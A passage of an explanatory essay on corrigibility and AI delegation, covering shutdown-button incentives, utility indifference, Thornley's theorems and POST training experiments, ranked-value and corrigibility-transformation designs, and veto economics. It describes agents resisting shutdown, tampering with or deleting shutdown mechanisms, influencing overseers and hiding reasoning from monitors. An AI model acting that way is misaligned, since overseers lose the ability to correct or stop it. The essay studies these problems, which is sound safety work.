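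If Rob doesn't look, the white box is worth $1 and the black one $0.50, so it takes the white one. If Rob looks, it will become confident that the predictor expected it to look, and will take the black box. But looking doesn't change what is in the boxes, so by Rob's present credences the black box is still worth only $0.50, and Rob should not look out of the window. This calculation uses *causal decision theory*, which judges an act by what it brings about.

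An agent may also turn down free information if it follows *evidential decision theory*, which judges an act by what it would be evidence for. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take a closed box alone or take both the box and another $1,000. A predictor has put a million dollars in the box only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000. An agent that follows the evidential theory takes only the closed box. If it looked inside first, it would take all the money whatever it saw. A predictor who foresaw this would have left the box empty, so the agent refuses to look.

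Refusing free information may be reasonable when somebody has arranged the outcomes around a prediction of what the agent will do. It would be less reasonable for Rob to avoid consulting Alice merely because asking is a bad sign. Suppose Rob usually asks her only about doubtful hotels, so the bookings it asks about turn out worse on average. Not asking wouldn't improve the hotel, just as avoiding the doctor doesn't make anyone healthier. A defender of evidential decision theory could add that Rob already knows why the hotel is doubtful, so deciding to ask gives it no further evidence that the hotel is bad.

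### When asking changes what the principal wants

Getting information can also change how good the outcomes are. In another of Schwarz's examples, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because she enjoys the suspense. If she finds out who the villain is before choosing, she will prefer the biography, so she reasonably declines to find out. A reader of Schwarz's post suggests treating the novel with suspense and the novel without it as different options. Finding out who the villain is then removes an option, so the information isn't free.

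Rob would have a similar reason not to ask Alice about a surprise birthday trip. She might agree that asking would spoil the surprise, even though she would lose her veto if he didn't ask.

Asking can also change Alice's preferences, a possibility Neth sets aside. In the original hotel example, booking outright was worth 10 and deferring was worth 18. Suppose being asked makes Alice think about the price, and this puts her off a fraction f of the hotels she would otherwise have enjoyed. Deferring is now worth (1 − f) × 18, which is less than 10 if f is more than 4/9. In that case Rob would book without asking, even though Alice never misstates her preferences and Rob never misreads them.

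Whether Rob is right to do so depends on why she changes her mind. If the question only makes her anxious about a cost she can easily afford, Rob might be doing her a kindness. If it reminds her of a bill she has to pay, booking without asking would stop her from using what she knows.

The way Rob asks could also make Alice *easier* to please. Suppose a glowing description would win her over in half the cases where she would otherwise have refused, and that she would then value the hotel at 30 on average. If Rob counts the preferences she ends up with, the glowing description is worth

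0.6 × 30 + 0.2 × 30 = 24,

compared with 18 for a neutral question. If Rob counts the preferences she started with, the hotels it talked her into are worth −20 on average, and the description is worth

0.6 × 30 − 0.2 × 20 = 14.

If Rob counts her final preferences, it will ask for permission every time and will have an incentive to word its questions so that she rarely refuses. Neth reports that Russell similarly worries that social media algorithms may have an incentive to change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

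Requiring Rob to ask wouldn't remove this incentive, because it comes from the goal the designers gave Rob. They could tell Rob to serve only Alice's original preferences, but then Rob would wrongly count the booking as a loss if she changed her mind for a good reason, such as learning about a pool from the description. The designers would need a way to distinguish informing Alice from merely persuading her, and the off-switch game doesn't provide one.

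## Building an agent that accepts a veto whatever it believes

So far, Rob has accepted Alice's veto only when its own calculations favoured doing so. Those calculations can go wrong if Rob misunderstands Alice, and even when they are right, Rob has less reason to defer as it learns what she wants. Some researchers have therefore tried to design an agent's goals or preferences so that it accepts a veto whatever it believes about the person holding it.

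### The conditions for corrigibility

The usual starting point is *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues that introduced the term. In Thorstad's restatement, a corrigible agent meets four conditions:

1. It tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
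4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

These conditions require more than the off-switch game does. For example, if the wire to Rob's off switch comes loose and Rob notices but says nothing, it hasn't resisted anyone, but it fails the third condition.

Soares and colleagues also set narrower conditions, paraphrased by Nayebi, for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and should neither stop people from pressing it nor get them to press it. Any new agents it creates should accept shutdown too. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal. Without the rule against getting people to press the button, an agent that preferred being off might misbehave on purpose to alarm its programmers.

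### Utility indifference

One early idea was to give the agent a normal goal to pursue until someone presses the button, and a shutdown goal to pursue afterward. Suppose Rob expects a utility of 10 from its normal goal if it stays on, and 1 from the shutdown goal if someone presses the button and it shuts down neatly. Rob would lose 9 if someone pressed the button, so it has a reason to prevent that. If a neat shutdown were worth 15, Rob would have a reason to get someone to press the button. Designers can't solve this by picking a better number, because they don't know in advance how much Rob can achieve under either goal.

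The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed that the agent should calculate the adjustment for itself. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes his proposal, which adds a compensating term, θ, to the shutdown goal:

θ = best expected normal utility − best expected shutdown utility.

Here θ is 10 − 1 = 9. Rob now expects 10 whether or not someone presses the button, so it gains nothing by preventing or causing a press. After a press, Rob still shuts down, because adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change which outcome is best.

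A problem arises when Rob can alter its own code. Suppose it could delete its shutdown function and so keep working after a press. That would be a disaster under the shutdown goal, worth −100.

| | Rob keeps the function | Rob deletes the function |
|---|---|---|
| Utility if nobody presses | 10 | 10 |
| Shutdown utility if someone presses | 1 | −100 |
| Compensating term θ | 9 | 110 |
| Total if someone presses | 10 | 10 |

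The compensating term makes up for the disaster, so Rob doesn't mind causing it. Rob will delete the function if doing so frees memory worth just 0.1 to its normal work. An indifferent agent has no reason to keep its switch working, so it will fail the third and fourth conditions whenever meeting them takes any effort. Arbital credits this objection to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein.

The calculation assumes that Rob expects θ to adjust to whatever it does. If Rob instead judges the future by today's θ, it will disapprove of its later selves because they will use other values, and may then want to interfere with them.

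An agent could instead be built to treat the probability of a button press as fixed, at 25 per cent for example, whatever it does. It then has no reason to try to change that probability, but it can still gain by controlling when a press happens. In Arbital's example, the agent buys a lottery ticket and arranges to press the button if the ticket loses. It assumes the button has a 75 per cent chance of staying unpressed, so it acts as if the ticket had a 75 per cent chance of winning.

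### Thornley's theorem

A cleverer choice of utilities looks unlikely to work, given three theorems that Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem*. The theorems apply to a wider class of agents than expected utility maximizers.

In the first theorem, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. These choices affect only the probability of a press, and have no effect on what would follow from a press or from the lack of one. The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent's preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible futures with a probability for each:

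- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else it could choose.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts what it will choose then.
- It doesn't mind tampering with the button for its own sake.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't care how a given probability is divided between them.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
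- It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a larger chance of getting A instead of B.

Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

Suppose, for example, that staying on is worth 10 to Rob and shutdown is worth 4. If Rob leaves the button alone, the chance of a press is 0.3, and Rob expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. If Rob tampers with the button to cut that chance to 0.1, it expects 9.4. If it raises the chance to 0.9, it expects 4.6. So Rob tampers to make a press less likely.

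Rob would have no reason to do either if it had no preference between staying on and shutting down. Thornley's second theorem implies that a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference. In his example, an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and it prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one.

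Suppose the agent finds a short run with three facts exactly as good as a long run with three facts. It must then prefer a short run with four facts to that long run. Each short run can therefore be exactly as good as at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs, and each preference may give it a reason to tamper with the button.

Thornley's third theorem suggests that the time or effort tampering usually takes won't protect the button. An agent that is ever willing to accept less now for more later will sometimes accept less now to cause or prevent a later button press. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. Useful agents need patience, so designers can't simply remove it.

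Thornley thinks the theorems are most helpful as a checklist, because a designer who wants an agent to leave its button alone has to make it violate at least one of the assumptions. An agent that violated the assumption of thinking one step ahead would be useless. Designers could try training an agent to dislike tampering, but tampering is a complicated idea, and Thornley doubts they could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough. Armstrong's compensating term violates the first assumption, since its size depends on what else the agent could do, but it leads to the problems above.

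### Preferences only between runs of the same length

The second theorem also assumes that the agent can compare any two prospects, either preferring one or finding them exactly equal. Economists call this assumption *completeness*, and Thornley's remedy is to drop it. Alice's preferences are incomplete if, as in the earlier example, she can't weigh her sleep against her budget. Taking another dollar off the price of a cheap hotel then wouldn't make her prefer it to a quiet one, though it would if she found the two exactly equal.

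Thornley proposes training agents to have gaps like this between any two runs of different lengths, while keeping their preferences between runs of the same length. The fact-finding agent would then prefer five facts to four when the runs are the same length, and have no preference in any of the 36 pairs. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) defines POST by what an agent does. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. An agent that satisfies POST and knows exactly what each action will lead to picks the length of its run at random, then does as well as it can in that time.

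Outside a simple game, an agent can rarely choose the length of its run with certainty. Thornley has proved that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a rule for uncertain situations called Neutrality+. If two options could lead to the same set of lengths, the agent chooses X over Y when

Σₗ u(X given length l) > Σₗ u(Y given length l).

This rule doesn't include the probability of each length. Cullen and colleagues compare an agent that follows it to a person who is certain she can't affect her chance of dying at any moment.

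In the tampering example, the agent adds 10 for a long run to 4 for a short one and gets 14, regardless of how likely each is. If tampering would lower each value by 0.5, the total would fall to 13, so the agent leaves the button alone. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (*Stochastic choice*), an earlier paper by Thornley and four co-authors, states more generally that the agent won't use resources to make one run length more likely than another.

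The same sum implies that the agent won't use resources to *protect* the button. If reconnecting a loose wire lowers both values by 0.5, a neutral agent also leaves the wire alone, unless its designers give it some other reason to fix it. If tampering lowers neither value, the totals are equal and the rule doesn't forbid it. Neutrality+ is therefore better suited to preventing resistance than to meeting Soares's third condition.

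An agent that ignores the probabilities can also make strange choices. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that such an agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Suppose Rob has a minute left after receiving a shutdown command that works 999 times in 1,000. It could write a handover note, worth 5 if the command works and nothing otherwise, or start a job, worth 6 if the command fails and nothing otherwise. A neutral Rob starts the job because 6 is more than 5.

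Arbital's lottery trick seems to work on this rule too, at least as Cullen and colleagues state it. Suppose Rob has a ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning 100, which it can collect only at the end of a long run. Normally the ticket adds 1 to the expected value of a long run. But if Rob arranges to be shut down early whenever the ticket loses, the ticket has won in every long run, so it adds 100. A neutral Rob therefore prefers this arrangement, even though it will almost certainly get Rob shut down early.

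### Training agents to be neutral

Cullen and colleagues tested whether training can produce POST. Their agents move around small grids collecting coins of different values. Each grid has a time limit and a button that extends the limit. In one example, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 within the original limit, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4.

The training repeats each grid 32 times and reduces the reward when an agent keeps choosing the same length. The reward for a coin of value c is

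λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where i is the number of the current attempt, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent on its second attempt gets about 0.95 times the basic reward for repeating its first choice and about 1.05 times for switching. If it picks the same length all 32 times, it gets less than a fifth of the basic reward on the last attempt.

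The agents can't remember their earlier choices, so they can't alternate. They do best by choosing the length at random. Dividing by m removes any advantage from having more time.

The experiments use two measures. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the lengths an agent chooses:

Neutrality = −Σₗ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l).

With two lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, one that splits its choices 75 to 25 scores 0.81, and one that always picks the same length scores 0. *Usefulness* measures how well the agent does in the time it has chosen:

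Usefulness = Σₗ Pr(l) × (average coins collected at length l) / (most it could collect at length l).

An agent that takes the coin worth 2 in every short run and the coin worth 4 in every long run has a Usefulness of 1, whichever length it chooses more often.

The agents trained on 976 grids, and the table gives their results on 200 new ones. The two learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, are standard methods for training agents by trial and error.

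| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0 |
| PPO, neutral reward | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0 |
| A2C, neutral reward | 0.74 | 0.77 |

An agent that chose one length about 79 per cent of the time on every grid would score a Neutrality of 0.75, so these agents still lean towards one length. The neutral agents' higher Usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues. The ordinary agents had been more useful on the training grids, and the team suspects that acting randomly stopped the neutral agents from adapting too closely to those grids.

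Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the choice. On 1,000 new prompts, it pressed the button and took the larger coin 436 times. The other 564 times, it left the button alone and took the smaller coin. A model with ordinary training pressed the button every time.

This result alone is little evidence about shutdown, since the test prompts were the training prompts with different numbers. A further test of 100 prompts let the models influence a human overseer to avoid shutdown. The ordinary model influenced the overseer 91 per cent of the time and the neutral model 47 per cent, which is about what random choice between the two options would give. The neutral model may have learned to choose randomly without losing its preference about shutdown.

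Newer results are more encouraging. A June 2026 post, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes a test in which models could pay to influence when they were shut down. Neutral training cut the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1 per cent or less. However, even a probability of 0.23 would be far too high for a system that could do serious damage.

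One step in Thornley's argument is still untested, namely that agents trained to satisfy POST will follow Neutrality+ when outcomes are uncertain. Cullen and colleagues plan to test it. They also intend POST as a safeguard for agents that have learned the wrong goals, which makes sense only if POST is easier to instil than the right goals. Thornley expects it to be, because the rule is simple and the length of a run is easy to observe and reward accurately.

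### When the request is itself evidence

Thorstad thinks Thornley's shutdown theorem leaves out something important, which is that an agent's preferences can depend on what it has been asked to do. When he asks his dog to drop something disgusting, the dog drops it. The dog would rather eat the thing, but when asked, it prefers to drop it. The theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to do anything.

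Thorstad adds a stage at the start, in which people can ask the agent to shut down. An agent that hears such a request should become more confident that something terrible will happen if it carries on. Suppose, as before, that staying on is worth 10 to Rob and shutdown is worth 4, but that Rob now has a credence q in a disaster worth −100 if it stays on. Staying on is worth

10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q,

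which is less than 4 once q exceeds about 5.5 per cent. Rob then has a reason to make sure that it does shut down.

The request can also make Rob dislike tampering with a button, even if it doesn't care about buttons as such, because tampering after Alice has asked it to stop would disregard her wishes. This would break Thornley's third assumption. Thorstad accepts that an agent might be badly confused about what people want, or indifferent to it, but he thinks anyone who expects this needs to argue for it. Thornley argues that it is hard to make an agent that *always* does what we want, but it doesn't follow that an agent would cause a catastrophe after people had emphatically warned it not to.

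This is the same argument as in the off-switch game, so it has the same limits. The robot that only wants to play chess would learn from a request that people want it to stop, but it would still assign staying on a value of 10, so its choice wouldn't change. Thornley's theorem remains true after a request, and implies that such a robot will tamper with its button.

Thorstad's objection is therefore stronger against using the theorem to predict catastrophe than against building a backstop. The theorem shows what follows if an agent prefers to stay on, but it doesn't estimate how often a real system would keep that preference after being asked to stop. Current models mostly stop when told to, but *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the seven models tested stopped in every scenario.

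### What a neutral agent gives up

Thorstad also objects that neutrality makes agents worse at their jobs. In his version of the grid, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses the button, which extends it to five. An ordinary agent presses the button and can then collect both coins. A neutral agent chooses at random between a two-step run and a five-step run, so it often collects only one coin.

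Both agents score 1 for Usefulness, because that measure compares a short run only with other short runs. The gap in what they collect can be as large as we like. The table assumes that a short run yields one coin.

| Coins available in five steps | Ordinary agent | Neutral agent, on average | Usefulness of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.5 | 1 |

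Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes. The man ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely. The neutral agent similarly does the best it can for each possible length of run, without considering that it could have had a longer one.

Cullen and colleagues had partly answered this before Thorstad published his paper. They agree that the average number of coins would be closer to what people normally mean by usefulness. But an agent could maximize that average only by always choosing the longer run, and they think an agent that prefers longer runs is liable to resist shutdown. They also cite Thornley's argument that Neutrality+ would let agents be useful in the ordinary sense. A person who believes she can't affect how long she will live can still train as a doctor and save for retirement.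 In the same way, a neutral Rob could plan Alice's travel for the next year. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested Thornley's claim.

The reply works for most of what Rob does, since booking a hotel hardly affects how long Rob will run. It doesn't help when the task needs a longer run. If Alice's conference were extended by a day and Rob were due to switch off that evening, a neutral Rob wouldn't go to any trouble to ask for more time. Some of this loss of usefulness is unavoidable, because an agent that will work to gain useful extra time also has a reason to resist losing it. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely resistance is without neutral training, which Thorstad and Thornley disagree about.

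### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi instead puts deference above everything else the agent wants. He first proves that no single reward signal can meet all of Soares's shutdown conditions in every environment where the agent can permanently replace its rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any real reward. In these environments, the agent will make that replacement rather than shut down.

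Nayebi therefore scores the agent separately on five things: deferring to the human, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that deference always takes priority.

Suppose the value of a hotel to Alice can range from −10 to 10, and the weights are 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1, in that order. If Rob books without asking, its deference score falls from 1 to −1, so it loses 2 × 73 = 146. The most it could gain is 84 for honesty, 41 for avoiding irreversible effects and 20 for the task, or 145 in total. Since this is less than 146, Rob asks, however good it thinks the hotel is.

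The result doesn't depend on what each side knows or how often the human makes mistakes. That is its great strength, but it also means the self-driving car would have to defer to the toddler. Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average. To prove that people benefit, he has to assume that the human vetoes any action she expects to be worse than having the agent off, and that being off isn't itself harmful on average.

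### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson's *corrigibility transformation* converts almost any goal into a version that leads an agent to accept shutdown. In Hudson's example, an agent wants to reach a target, and its path crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables such requests. If the designers forbid the agent to refuse requests, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it goes back and forth over the tile until it triggers a request.

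The transformation first gives the agent a way to refuse any request without penalty, which makes pressing the button pointless. The agent then predicts how well each action would serve its original goal *if it refused*, and receives that prediction as its reward even if it accepts. It also gets a small bonus for accepting. The numbers here are made up, and the bonus is 0.1.

| What the agent does | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
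|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the target, refusing shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Goes straight to the target, accepting shutdown | 6 | 10.1 |
| Presses the button first, refusing shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Presses the button first, accepting shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The original goal favours the first row and the new one favours the second. The agent receives its reward as soon as it selects an action and does not care about later rewards, so it has no reason to keep itself running. It also gets the bonus for being willing to accept a request, whether or not one arrives, so it gains nothing by triggering one.

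| | Nayebi's ranked values | Hudson's transformation |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof guarantees | In a single round, the agent always defers when it can, leaves the switch working and tells the truth | The agent has no incentive to avoid shutdown or a new goal, and does as well as under its original goal until a request arrives |
| What the proof assumes | Task values have a known limit, and the designers can score deference, honesty and the rest correctly | Refusing is free, every other way of blocking requests costs something, and the original goal doesn't value its own survival |
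| If the agent learns its scores or predictions imperfectly | Small errors allow a small, bounded chance of failure | Its behaviour depends on how well it predicts the value of refusing |
| New agents that it creates | A second theorem limits the chance of failure over many steps | An extension of the method covers them |

Hudson reports that the transformation produced corrigible behaviour in simple grids. When Hudson applied the idea to language models through instructions alone, the models hid their reasoning from a monitor much less often. This is useful evidence, but following a written instruction is different from having the goal the theorem describes.

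Nayebi's proof leaves much of the difficulty in the scoring, because somebody has to define honesty and irreversible effects or train a system to recognize them. He acknowledges that training a system to do this accurately remains a challenge. Hudson's method avoids this problem by treating all ways of blocking a request alike, including ways nobody has thought of. But it doesn't discourage blocking a request when doing so takes the agent no effort, so designers have to make sure that disrupting the channel always takes some effort.

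The two designs also give Alice different kinds of veto. Nayebi's Rob would propose the hotel and wait for her answer. Hudson's Rob would stop if she told it to, and would never choose a time to act *because* she was asleep. But if the best rate appeared at three in the morning, it could still book the non-refundable room, since the transformation doesn't make it wait for her to wake up.

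## When the principal gains from keeping the veto

Even if an agent accepted every veto, its principal would still have to decide which vetoes to keep. A veto takes her time, and she will sometimes refuse a good action by mistake. Economists have found that a veto can also make the agent's proposals less informative and discourage the agent from looking for good ones.

### A veto over a biased expert

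*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) studies a principal whose agent knows more than she does but wants something slightly different. Suppose the right amount to spend on Alice's hotel is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, in thousands of dollars. Her human assistant knows the right amount and she doesn't. But he collects loyalty points, so he always wants to spend 0.1 more than is right for her. Alice's loss is the square of the gap between what she spends and the right amount.

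If the principal delegates fully, the agent overspends by 0.1 every time and she loses 0.01. If she decides without consulting him, her best choice is to spend 0.5, and she loses an average of 1/12, or about 0.083.

She could also take his advice and then choose the amount herself. If he told her exactly what he wanted to spend, she would subtract 0.1, so he would inflate the figure. He can credibly tell her only whether the right amount is below or above 0.3, and she then spends 0.15 or 0.65. When the right amount is exactly 0.3, he wants to spend 0.4, which is equally far from both, so he has no reason to lie. Her average loss is about 0.031, three times what she loses by letting him overspend.

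If Alice delegates but keeps a veto, the assistant proposes an amount, and she either accepts it or falls back on a default, such as a standing reservation at 0.5. Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016), in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, confirm this result for a middling default. A game like this has many equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. Dessein used the most informative equilibrium then known, and Lubensky and Schmidbauer prove that no other is more informative. The table applies their solution to Alice's hotel. Each loss is the amount that range adds to her overall average loss.

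| Right amount | Spending under full delegation | Spending with a veto | Loss under full delegation | Loss with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.1 too much | 0.1 too much | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.1 too much | 0.5 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.1 too much | 0.7 | 0.0020 | 0.0027 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.1 too much | 0.9 | 0.0010 | 0.0023 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.1 too much | 0.1 too much | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
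| All amounts | | | 0.0100 | 0.0113 |

The veto helps Alice when the right amount is just below the default of 0.5, because the assistant settles for the default, but it hurts her when the right amount is just above. Suppose the right amount is 0.5 and the assistant would like to spend 0.6. If he proposed 0.6 only in that case, Alice would infer that 0.5 was right and refuse. To get anything above the default, he has to propose 0.7 for every right amount between 0.5 and 0.7. She accepts because the right amount is then 0.6 on average, which is as close to 0.7 as to the default. The veto makes him exaggerate, so Alice loses information that he would have used under full delegation.

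With a bias of 0.25, no advice from the assistant is credible. Lubensky and Schmidbauer's formulas give Alice a loss of about 0.059 with a veto and 0.0625 under full delegation, so the veto is slightly better. How large the bias must be for the veto to be worth keeping depends partly on the equilibrium. Even at a bias of 0.1, Alice can do as well with a veto as under full delegation if she refuses every proposal above 0.9. But this makes sense only if she takes a proposal of 0.95 as a sign that the default would suit her better, which seems far-fetched.

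### When a veto beats full delegation

Alice's loss also depends on the default, which is what she spends if she refuses. If a refusal leaves her with no booking, the default is 0 and her loss in the most informative equilibrium is 0.0107, still more than under full delegation. If the default is 0.9, her loss falls to 0.0087. The assistant then gets whatever he asks for up to 0.9, and she spends 0.9 whenever he would have wanted more. The veto works as a spending cap, much like the minimum savings rule that Amador and colleagues recommend for a person who expects to be tempted.

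Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, reaches the opposite conclusion to Dessein. In Marino's model, a veto is better than full delegation, no matter how small the disagreement, if the veto stops the agent from pursuing poor projects and such projects are common enough. Lubensky and Schmidbauer show that the difference depends on how often each case arises, rather than on Marino's low default, the explanation other economists had given.

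In the hotel example, the veto helps only when the right amount is between 0.4 and 0.5. A tenth of cases fall in that range, too few to make up for the exaggeration elsewhere. If more than a quarter of cases fell there, and the rest kept their relative frequencies, Alice would do better with the veto. So she should keep it for decisions where the usual choice is often right and the agent tends to propose a little more.

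Lubensky and Schmidbauer also apply their model to a doctor who earns more by treating more. The patient can refuse a treatment but can't prescribe another, so she has only a veto. The doctor recommends too much treatment and distorts the diagnosis so that she won't refuse. Lubensky and Schmidbauer find that the lost information can harm her more than the extra treatment. Insurance that lowers her share of the price helps both patient and doctor, because it brings her preferences closer to his, which gives him less reason to mislead her.

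This matters when training has left an AI system with a slight, steady preference for something other than what its principal wants, and the system can predict which proposals people will refuse. It doesn't affect an agent that wants exactly what its principal wants, like the robot in the off-switch game.

### The effect on the agent's effort

So far the assistant has known the right answer from the start. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, study an agent who has to work to find it. They distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what happens. A busy principal may have formal authority but not real authority, because she approves whatever her better-informed agent suggests.

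In their model, the agent's effort e is the probability that he finds out what each project is worth, and E is the same probability for the principal. If she keeps formal authority and finds out, she picks her own favourite project and his effort is wasted. His favourite project is worth b to him, so he increases his effort until the burden of a little more equals its expected benefit to him, (1 − E)b. That benefit falls as E rises, so he works less when she is more likely to overrule him.

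Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Alice's favourite project is worth 10 to her and the agent's favourite is worth 9 to her. To him, his favourite is worth 0.8 and hers is worth half as much. His effort is tiring enough that he chooses e = 0.8(1 − E) if she can overrule him, and e = 0.8(1 − E/2) if she can't. He works harder in the second case because he still gets his favourite project when they both find out. The table leaves out whatever time Alice spends on her own research.

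| Chance that Alice finds out (E) | Agent's effort if she can overrule him | Her payoff | Agent's effort if she delegates | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 7.2 | 0.80 | 7.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 6.5 | 0.68 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 6.8 | 0.60 | 7.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 9.1 | 0.44 | 9.0 |

If Alice keeps her authority, a 30 per cent chance of knowing the answer leaves her worse off than no chance, because the agent reduces his effort by more than she contributes. She should keep authority over things she already knows very well, where she hardly needs his effort. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect firms to keep control of their core business and delegate less familiar activities.

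The agent may also hold back information that would help her investigate. He gains from telling her only if he would get more, on average, when she finds her favourite project than when she leaves the search to him. In the table, this condition fails when E is 0.3, because he expects 0.56 × 0.8 ≈ 0.45 from his own search and 0.4 from her favourite project.

In this model, Alice can replace the agent's project with her own as well as veto it. A veto alone would discourage him less, and might even make him work harder. Aghion and Tirole consider an agent with a pet project that harms the firm. If it is worth 0.5 to him and he is free to choose it, finding something better gains him only 0.3, so his effort drops from 0.8 to 0.3. If the principal can veto the pet project, the agent has to look for another.

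They also distinguish overruling from ordinary monitoring. When everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing, such as stealing from the firm, closer checking improves behaviour. Checking discourages effort when the principal uses it to replace the agent's judgement with her own. One compromise is to let the agent start without approval and make it hard to stop him, so that she intervenes only when a lot is at stake. An observer with an emergency off switch is in a similar position, though this arrangement works only for actions she can still stop.

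Whether any of this applies to software depends on how its developers reward it. A system rewarded only for completed actions could learn to avoid work that people often reject.

### Delegating every decision or only some

In Dessein's model, the principal knows exactly how biased her agent is. Herrmann and colleagues think this is unrealistic for AI systems, and ask when a principal should delegate if she is unsure of both what the agent wants and what it knows.

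A principal gains from delegating *every* decision she might face only if the agent is almost perfectly aligned with her. If they have the same values, she needs total trust in its expectations. If their values may differ, she must agree with the agent about which of any two actions is better once she learns exactly what it believes and wants. If she would still rank two actions differently from the agent after learning this, she might face a choice between them that matters only if the agent has exactly those beliefs and values. She would do better to make that choice herself.

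Delegating only some decisions is much easier to justify. Alice can let an assistant who collects loyalty points book trains, or choose between two hotels that give no points.

Even when the agent has useful information, a fairly small difference between its values and the principal's can cancel the benefit of that information. In one of the paper's examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and leaving it shut is worth 0. Alice, the principal, would open it, for an average of 2. Bob, the agent, can first rule out one of the two numbers that aren't in the box. But opening it is worth either 4 more or 3 less to him than to her, with equal probability, and she doesn't know which.

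The paper gives Bob a much worse score than Alice. However, the printed total omits two gains, a 3 and an 8, that appear in the paper's appendix, and the scoring method counts a missed prize as a loss. Expected payoffs are easier to interpret. There are twelve equally likely cases, and Bob opens the box in eight of them: two where it contains −5, three where it contains 3 and three where it contains 8. Alice therefore gets

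(2 × (−5) + 3 × 3 + 3 × 8) / 12 = 23/12, or about 1.92.

| Arrangement | Alice's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Alice decides alone | 2 |
| Bob decides and wants what she wants | 2.33 |
| Bob decides with his own preferences | 1.92 |
| Bob proposes, and Alice has a veto but can't look inside | 1.92 |
| Bob proposes, and Alice looks inside before approving | 2.75 |
| Alice looks inside every box and decides herself | 3.67 |

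Alice would gain 0.33 from delegating if Bob shared her values, but because his preferences differ from hers, she loses slightly. A veto doesn't help her if she can't look inside the boxes. The ones Bob proposes to open are worth nearly 2.9 on average, so she has no reason to refuse any of them.

The veto becomes useful once the principal can test Bob's proposals, because she can then reject the two boxes containing −5. Each test is worth 1.25 to her on average, so she should skip it if the effort of testing outweighs that gain. She still does worse than she would by testing every box herself, because she never hears about the good boxes he leaves shut.

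The 2.75 figure assumes Bob makes the same proposals as before. If he knew Alice would test them, he could propose more freely, because she would protect him from the −5 too. He would now prefer to propose an 8 in one of the cases where he used to leave it unopened, which raises her payoff to at least 3.42. So a reliable check can improve an agent's proposals, whereas Dessein's uninformed principal makes them worse.

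Herrmann and colleagues also consider *reach*, their term for the decisions an agent can get access to. In another example, Alice can choose from three kinds of box and Bob from five, and both judge boxes the same way. If each gets one kind at random, Alice averages about 0.67 and Bob 1.9, so she would gain by delegating even if he kept a fee of 1.2. Reach can also count against delegation, because an agent with more options has more ways to do harm. The paper mentions sophisticated manipulation as an option that an AI system might have and its principal wouldn't.

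### Choosing when to ask and when to check

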